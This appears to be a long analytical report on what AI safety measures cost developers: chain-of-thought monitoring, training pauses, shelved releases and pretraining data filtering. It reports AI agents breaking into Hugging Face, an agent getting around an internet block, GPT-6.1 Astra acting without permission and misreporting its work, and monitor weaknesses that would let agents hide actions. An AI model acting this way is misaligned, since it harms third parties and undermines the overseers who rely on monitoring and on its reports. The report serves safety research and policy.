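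Building such tests is mostly a one-time expense, and other developers can reuse them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a cheaper method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model rate whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They suggest that developers use this method to see how design decisions affect readability, as a complement to tests under pressure.

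### A smaller model that writes more

To find out what developers give up for monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several reasoning efforts, which control how much it writes before answering, and compared models with the same average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME and CodeForces programming problems.

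OpenAI's researchers found that a developer planning to run a large model at low reasoning effort could often run a smaller one at higher effort instead, which would be about as capable and easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations without writing it out. The smaller model has to write down more of the steps.

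Length probably explains part of the advantage, since longer outputs are often easier to monitor whatever model produced them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) controls for length by comparing two models of similar size at similar output lengths. OpenAI's comparison holds capability constant and lets length vary, which is useful to a developer choosing what to deploy but doesn't isolate the effect of size.

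OpenAI calls the price of this swap a "monitorability tax", and it uses the term in two senses. One is the extra computing that the smaller model needs to match the larger one. The other is the capability a developer loses by spending that extra computing on the smaller model when it could have let the larger one reason for longer. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small. Neither version of the tax has a single size, because it depends on which two models and which reasoning efforts a developer compares. If c is the cost of a token and n the number of tokens written, the first version is

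$$T = \frac{c_{\text{small}}\,n_{\text{small}}}{c_{\text{large}}\,n_{\text{large}}} - 1$$

In an invented example, a large model uses 4 units of computing per token and solves 70% of a set of problems after writing 1,000 tokens on each, or 4,000 units per problem. A small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 6,000 tokens per problem to solve 70%, or 6,000 units, so the tax is 50%. With 6,000 units per problem, the large model could have written 1,500 tokens and might have solved 73%. Choosing the small model therefore means either using 50% more computing or giving up three percentage points of capability. A developer whose customers are content with 70% should count the extra computing, while one that is short of chips should count the lost points, since it would have used the chips either way.

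Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of what OpenAI spent running GPT-5 suggests how much a 50% tax would matter. Applied to every request, it would have taken more than half of the revenue left after paying for inference. Applied only to the tenth of the spending where misbehavior would do the most harm, it would have taken a tenth as much. (The formula leaves out the cost of reading the request, which is lower on a small model, so long inputs reduce the tax.)

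Customers may also wait longer. In the invented example, the small model writes six times as many tokens, so the answer takes twice as long even if the model writes three times as fast. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

A small model that reasons longer can match a large one that barely reasons, but more reasoning eventually stops helping, and the hardest tasks will be beyond the small model. A developer that insisted on readable reasoning for those tasks would have to turn them down, and the recurring cost would become a capability limit. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested them on the kinds of task they had trained on, so the exact trade-off may well differ elsewhere. One mid-sized model's results were noticeably out of line with the others.

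### The monitor's bill

Reading a model's reasoning also costs money. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use in which the model uses tools, for example to run code or browse the web. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has "significant compute cost". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also monitors all of its internal Astra traffic that uses tools, including training runs and evaluations. Customers don't pay for that internal work, so monitoring it is closer to a research expense that grows with the amount of research.

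OpenAI has not quantified either cost. In an exchange quoted by the newsletter thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

Token prices roughly suggest that the reasoning is the cheap part to check. At launch, Claude Fable 5's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. If a monitor cost as much per token as the model it monitored, reading the chain of thought would add 20% to the cost of writing it, while reading the model's input would double the cost of that input. A monitor at a tenth of the price would add 2% and 10%, respectively. Astra's production monitor reads the inputs, tool calls and tool results as well as the chain of thought, and in long jobs most of that text is probably files and tool output.

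Long jobs also raise the question of how often the monitor should check. If an agent works through 20 steps of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads 210 steps' worth of text instead of 20. OpenAI's internal reviewer avoids most of this rereading by examining recent activity. For leading training runs and for internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes for this traffic.

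OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, starting with the kind of cheap probe that Anthropic uses to screen for misuse. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass to the next layer, a model that reviews it, to catch what they missed. If the probes flag a share f, the reviewer sees

$$f + 0.05\,(1-f)$$

of the traffic. With f at 5%, that is 9.75%, so the random sample nearly doubles the reviewer's work. It also sets a floor, since the reviewer would read 5% of the traffic even if the probes flagged nothing. Leading training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which in this example makes review about ten times as expensive for each unit of traffic.

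Better monitoring costs more because it takes more computing. In the 2025 study, larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. Performance improved faster with extra computing when the monitor could see the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers.

A developer could also pay for more reasoning only where there is doubt. OpenAI's researchers asked models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. Detection improved, especially for models that had reasoned briefly, though OpenAI calls these results preliminary. If a developer did this for 1% of answers and each follow-up cost half as much as the original answer, the total bill would rise by 0.5%, plus the cost of reviewing the follow-ups.

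### What a developer gives up in training

Some of the cost of readable reasoning is indirect, because developers may have to give up a useful training method. The most direct way to improve a model's reasoning would be to grade it during training, but a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to produce it whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant direct grading of this kind. Pressure to keep reasoning short has a similar drawback because it encourages the model to write less down. A developer that relaxes this pressure has more reasoning to read but pays for longer answers, so this training choice adds another running cost.

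A model's design also affects how readable its reasoning is. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient architecture in which text passes through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes the next token. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how monitorable their models are. Giving up an efficient architecture would be expensive for a company acting alone, because rivals could use it to offer the same quality for less.

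Developers may not have to give up every unusual design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that drafts and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. The model was about as monitorable as its conventional counterpart on OpenAI's tests. That may be partly because it wrote the blocks in order, each following from the last, as an ordinary model does with tokens. The researchers still suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways a reader cannot see.

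OpenAI's later research suggests that keeping reasoning readable could require sacrificing much more than one architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined two warning signs, which were how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some architecture changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The two signs are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, as the researchers acknowledge, but the changes that can increase them are among the main ways of making a model more capable. A developer that avoided all these changes to protect readability would give up much of its progress, and I expect no company to do so alone.

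### What GPT-6 Astra implies for the size of the cost

In 2025, OpenAI found from two training runs that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not noticeably reduce monitorability. But Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chain of thought is less likely to contain evidence of misbehavior, and the model's control over that text increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the increase in control.

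Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer a setting that switches reasoning off. It doesn't say this is because of monitoring, but if it is, customers with simple requests are going without a faster and cheaper product.

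Monitoring could become cheaper as a result, since a shorter chain of thought takes less computing to read. But the monitor would also detect less, and the cost of detecting as much as before has probably risen, because extra computing spent on monitoring helped most when the reasoning was informative. Switching to a smaller model probably costs more as well, because the more a large model can do without writing out its reasoning, the more a smaller, more readable model has to write to match it. The "small" loss of capability that OpenAI reported in 2025 came from models much weaker than Astra, and the loss could be much larger on long tasks with tools.

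As a model's behavior improves, each serious flag takes more reading to find. OpenAI treats a model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. In its simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was one flag for roughly every 1,600 tasks instead of every 740, so finding each one takes more than twice as much reading. Because OpenAI judged misbehavior there from the chain of thought, some of the improvement may come from reasoning that reveals less.

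If monitorability keeps falling, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehavior, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra continued the decline in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the decline in future training runs and for substitutes, such as monitors that read a model's activations directly. Finding a substitute would be a research expense, but judging by probes, it could be cheap to run. For now, OpenAI is paying to monitor chains of thought from which it can learn less than it could from the previous model's.

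## Delay: OpenAI's training pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Besides monitoring its training runs, OpenAI stopped some of them in 2026 until it could make them safer. It also dropped a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic put off training a new model and, under a government order, took another off sale for 19 days.

The cost of a delay depends on when it happens. If a developer puts off training, its existing products keep selling, its chips can do other work, and it may make up some of the time later. If it holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training but earns nothing from it yet. If it withdraws a model after release, customers who built on that model have to move their work, and some will move it to a competitor.

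### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In response, OpenAI halted its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened the training environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI announced this pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

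By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, which was Astra's possible ability to carry out cyberattacks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without a person's help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so capabilities research probably lost the most time.

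OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until August 28. How long this delayed the run is unclear, because OpenAI has not published when it would otherwise have gone ahead. It is also unclear whether the run had already begun, since the August post calls it "planned" and the September post describes restarting it.

GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). The August 7 decision therefore delayed the release by at most 27 days, and probably less, since OpenAI still had testing to do. The company had told the White House that it planned to delay the release, but *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew the original date.

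OpenAI's own tests suggest the delay was useful. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI also credits alignment work begun long before, so the delay explains only part of the improvement. However, in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions that result but gives too little detail to explain the difference.

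OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, although the share varies a lot between workloads. Monitoring continued after training resumed, so it became a recurring cost.

#### The second pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

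Training resumed on October 1, so this pause lasted 11 days at most. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in the meantime OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, so some of the benefit went to people outside OpenAI.

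### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident, in October. It was supposed to need less human help than GPT-6 Astra on long tasks. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan after internal tests. The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

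Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between persistence and caution. The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less likely to give up on a hard task, but a model that keeps going is also more likely to do things it shouldn't.

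It is debatable how much of this delay was a safety cost. An AI model that misreports its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, because a company that gives an agent access to its files wants to know what the agent did. A developer with no interest in safety might also have held the model back, though perhaps not for as long.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers got the upgrade 17 to 47 days late, depending on the intended day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If GPT-6.2 is also better than GPT-6.1 would have been, OpenAI spent part of the delay on ordinary improvement.

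OpenAI still had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and that the company had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the news broke. So the only sales OpenAI lost were the extra ones GPT-6.1 would have brought. It may also have wasted some of what it spent on training GPT-6.1, depending on how much of the work went into GPT-6.2, which OpenAI has not explained.

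Anthropic's longest release delay was probably for Mythos. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and made this estimate after the fact.

### Taking Claude Fable 5 off sale

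*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives June 12 as the date of the US export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and the model stayed off sale for 19 days. A withdrawal can cost more per day than a late release. If Anthropic had launched 19 days later, customers would have kept using its older models. Instead, some had already moved work to Fable 5 and had to move it back, and competitors had 19 days to win them over. The suspension also used up part of the short time that a new model is the best available. Leading models between February 2024 and June 2026 kept their lead for a median of about seven weeks, and 19 days is 39% of that. Most customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic kept much of their business, but those who had bought Fable 5 for tasks that Opus couldn't do had no substitute from Anthropic.

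The suspension is a poor guide to what safety costs a careful developer, because Anthropic didn't choose it. If its tests of weaker models were right, Anthropic lost 19 days of sales and got very little safety in return. When a developer chooses a delay, it is at least trying to fix a problem it believes exists.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted it. A commenter on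 the post adds that Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the company even after January.

Tech Trenches is sceptical, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in October, in the risk section of its stock-market prospectus, and presented it as an example of responsibility only after the listing. The blogger concedes that the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there carries legal risk. But it doesn't show that the delay was six weeks long or that safety was the only reason for it.

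The blog's better point is that no product Anthropic was about to sell came late. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. A pretraining delay affects products that are many months away, so it can do little harm now and more harm later. Anthropic might also recover some of the six weeks by shortening other steps. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

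### Late for other reasons

A safety delay is only the extra time that a safety measure adds, and the gap between training a model and releasing it also includes other work. A commenter in the forum discussion *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* estimates that GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned. But that work also taught the model to follow instructions, as similar work had with InstructGPT, and customers would have wanted that anyway. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same commenter estimates a gap of two to nine months, depending on which version Amodei meant in a remark about its training.

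Testing time shrank as competition grew. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days instead of the months it had once given them. OpenAI attributed this partly to automated tests. Automation may have helped, but it doesn't shorten the wait for problems that show up only after long use.

Hardware can also delay a model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends suggest. A developer waiting for chips could describe the wait as caution, and outsiders would struggle to tell. OpenAI's 2026 pauses are easier to attribute to safety than most delays, because each followed a specific incident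 or test result and OpenAI published what it changed before resuming.

### The price of two weeks

No company has published what a delay cost it, so the figures here are arithmetic based on industry trends. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capabilities, on which the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Two weeks at that pace comes to

$$15 \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

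Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months (17.3 weeks), then in two weeks it grows by a factor of

$$2^{2/17.3} \approx 1.08$$

or about 8%. Two weeks is also two-sevenths of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically keeps its lead. The table applies the same arithmetic to the delays of 2026 whose length is roughly known.

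| Delay | Length | Points on Epoch's index | Growth in task length | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement-learning pause | 2 weeks | 0.6 | 8% | 29% |
| OpenAI's September pause | up to 11 days | up to 0.5 | up to 6% | up to 22% |
| From GPT-6.1's planned release to GPT-6.2 | 17–47 days | 0.7–1.9 | 10–31% | 35–96% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 6 weeks | at least 1.7 | at least 27% | at least 86% |

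These are upper estimates for any one company because they assume that a pause delays the product by its full length. Two weeks without reinforcement learning delays a release by two weeks only if nothing else was holding it up. OpenAI continued smaller runs and security work during its pauses, and some of that work would have been necessary later anyway.

Few customers would notice the 0.6-point difference from a two-week delay, but the leading models are so close that such a small gap can decide which of them is ahead.

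The financial loss from a delay depends on how many customers would have paid for the old model in the meantime. By Sevilla and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI took in about $1.5 billion a month and spent about $1 billion of it on inference. The difference is roughly $230 million over two weeks. If older models would have brought in 90% of that anyway, a two-week delay would have cost about $23 million. The loss would be closer to $70 million if OpenAI had already committed to paying for the chips, since it would then lose revenue without saving on inference. The 90% is a guess, and at 50% both losses would be five times as large.

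### Rivals that wait, and leads that grow

A delay matters commercially because others keep moving. If a developer waits for a time d, its rivals wait for d_r, and the field advances at a speed v, the ground it loses to them is

$$v\,(d - d_r)$$

If all developers wait equally, none loses ground to the others, although they all earn revenue later than they could have. OpenAI could not count on this in August. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November Anthropic was waiting as well, and OpenAI had probably regained some of the ground it lost.

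Stopping permanently while competitors continue would be much worse. A summary from Fudan University describes the argument that a laboratory that did this would fall behind technically and commercially, and would also fail to achieve its wider safety aims. The argument is weaker against a two-week pause, after which the developer is still close enough to its competitors to influence them.

However, companies that use AI to build AI may be raising the speed v. According to Tech Trenches, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that capability on well-specified tasks there was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay used to. In the extreme case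 that Kokotajlo described, where one system improves itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive lead, timing could matter more than anything else.

Anthropic's other measure deals directly with this feedback. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Sales need not wait, so the cost is only the extra speed that the new model would have given to research. If the new model would make that research 20% faster than the old one (an invented figure), the wait costs

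$$0.20 \times 14 = 2.8 \text{ days}$$

of research at the old speed. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would cost 12 to 18. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, it is a recurring cost even though each instance is a delay, and it would rise as AI contributes more to the research.

### Whether waiting pays for itself

Some of the cost of a delay might come back if the delay prevents an accident. Suppose that a precaution takes d days, that it lowers the chance of an incident by q, and that an incident would itself stop work for D days. Counting lost time alone, the precaution pays if

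$$qD > d$$

The Hugging Face incident led to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, so D was at least 14 days. If D were exactly 14 days, a two-week precaution would break even only if it removed the risk completely, and a three-day precaution would need to lower the chance of an incident by about 21 percentage points. D was actually larger, because the largest run waited until August 28 and some Astra work waited longer, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to calculate it.

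This comparison leaves out an advantage of acting early. OpenAI had to secure its research environments whether or not a breakout occurred, and it could have done much of that work while training continued. After the incident, it had to stop training and do the work in a hurry. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports doing security work in advance more clearly than it supports waiting.

The kind of delay also matters. Most of the break-ins on KTVU's list at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta came to light as accidents in tests, with no customer involved. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in a test run by an outside company, and Google's Gemini got into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Releasing the models later would not have prevented these accidents, but postponing the tests until the environments were secure might have.

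OpenAI's August pause also did not prevent another incident in September. It may have limited the damage, since OpenAI's monitors noticed the September agent within 15 minutes. In July, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

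The argument works better for release delays in the case of Fable 5. An extra week before launch would, on average, have saved as much time as it took if it had lowered the chance of the 19-day suspension by about 37 percentage points. The government knew about the problem within three days of the launch, so a week of the right outside testing might well have found it beforehand. But Anthropic thought the technique was minor and might have released the model anyway. To avoid the suspension, it would have needed to learn what the government would object to, which it could not have learned from more safety testing alone.

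Developers also don't bear all the damage that a delay might prevent. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity involving its agents, and each had to find out what had happened on its systems. A developer that considers only its own lost time will delay less than it would if it had to compensate those organizations for theirs.

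## Knowledge left out of training data

A developer can also deal with a danger before training by removing the relevant text from the training data. Filtering takes little computing and adds nothing to the cost of a request, but the model lacks that knowledge for as long as it is in use. In most published experiments, researchers have tried to remove biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon.

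### From a keyword list to a trained model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in the most detail. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

They first built a list of keywords by having Meta's Llama 3.3 go through about 15,000 papers that experts had linked to biological weapons and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in everyday writing. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. A program searched for them in the training text, which consisted mostly of about 410 million web documents. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set.

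A classifier, a small language model trained on almost 200,000 labeled examples, then checked the flagged documents and put back those it rated as harmless. This second check was more accurate than the first but still very cautious, and removed anything with more than about a 1% estimated chance of being hazardous. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it set the safety margin for Claude Fable 5. The researchers then trained the model on the remaining documents, adding other text so that every model learned from the same amount.

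Teaching a finished model to refuse changes how it responds but leaves the knowledge in its weights, where a jailbreak or a little further training can bring it out. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, refusals and input filters can only plausibly work when users reach the model through a service that the developer monitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without those filters, so removing knowledge is one of the few protections its developer can build in.

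### Removing whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Many of its answers are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 of its 1,273 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version, the model was not given the options, and the researchers checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

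The table shows the results in percentages. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
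| Keywords, with the classifier in the final training stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored near chance when the answer options were hidden but well above it when the options were shown, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The general scores barely changed. The third model's higher average comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on Lambada. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have made a model much better at predicting the last word of a story, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs. A loss of a point or two would therefore be hard to detect.

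Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored every document for harmfulness, with no keyword stage, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

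Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, the researchers report the loss as a share of the score above chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The same calculation gives a loss of 42% to 50% for O'Brien and colleagues' models when the answer options are shown and at least 84% when they are hidden. Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop on chemistry and biology exam questions, MMLU, prose or code, and the results in mathematics were noisy. But the unfiltered model scored only 9 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Anthropic described the models only as medium-sized.

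Adding a stricter second classifier did not help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, had been the best classifier at spotting harmful documents in a preliminary test, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. Chen, Tucker and colleagues therefore used it as a second step after the small model. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that the preliminary test was misleading because it used documents written by language models, which look different from real training text.

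### Removing single tokens

A mostly harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences. Removing the whole document also removes its harmless content, but if the document stays in, the model may learn from the hazardous sentences. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of that size are too weak to have dangerous skills, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

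To label the tokens, the researchers used a tool that splits the activations of Google's Gemma 2 model into thousands of features, about 600 of which related to medicine. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring words that activated any of them. They then trained a classifier that needed less compute on these labels. It read the text in both directions because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. In one version of the experiment, the model could still read the medical tokens as context but never learned to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

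Rathi and Radford measured the loss in computing. They took the filtered model's error in predicting medical text and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computing used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs for the same error}}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold when blank markers replaced the medical tokens and about 30-fold when the filter removed whole documents. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

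The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. The correctness of answers to common health questions fell tenfold by one of Rathi and Radford's figures and up to twentyfold by another.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Their simulations showed that a small rise in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text and training a larger model, but this somewhat reduced performance in every subject.

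#### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model that lacks knowledge does not necessarily decline to answer. The models without medical knowledge wrote fluent nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer would probably still want to train its model to refuse such questions, and other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text made this kind of training harder.

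Rathi and Radford found the opposite for models trained with blank markers. After refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. If that result holds for commercial models, a crude data filter could cause false refusals on subjects unrelated to the danger.

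The token-filtered models could still identify text as medical, but they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore be unable to train such a model to discuss one filtered area and refuse another.

### Evo 2

Genome models learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, one of the largest, has versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) reports the model's results. Evo 2's developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from all the main branches of life. NVIDIA, which helped develop it, lists the viruses of eukaryotes as the one safety exclusion for both Evo 2 and its predecessor. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants, so the exclusion covers the viruses that infect people.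 The developers left these viruses out of the training data as a precaution against misuse, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

Filtering genome data by organism is presumably easier than filtering ordinary text. Genome databases normally record which organism a sequence came from, so nobody has to guess whether a given passage is hazardous.

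Leaving certain viruses out of Evo 2's training data had the intended effect. ScienceBlog reports that the model performs poorly on the excluded viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks. It kept its abilities with viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers used it to design new viruses of this kind, and 16 of the designs, about 5.6%, reproduced and suppressed the bacteria they were meant to attack.

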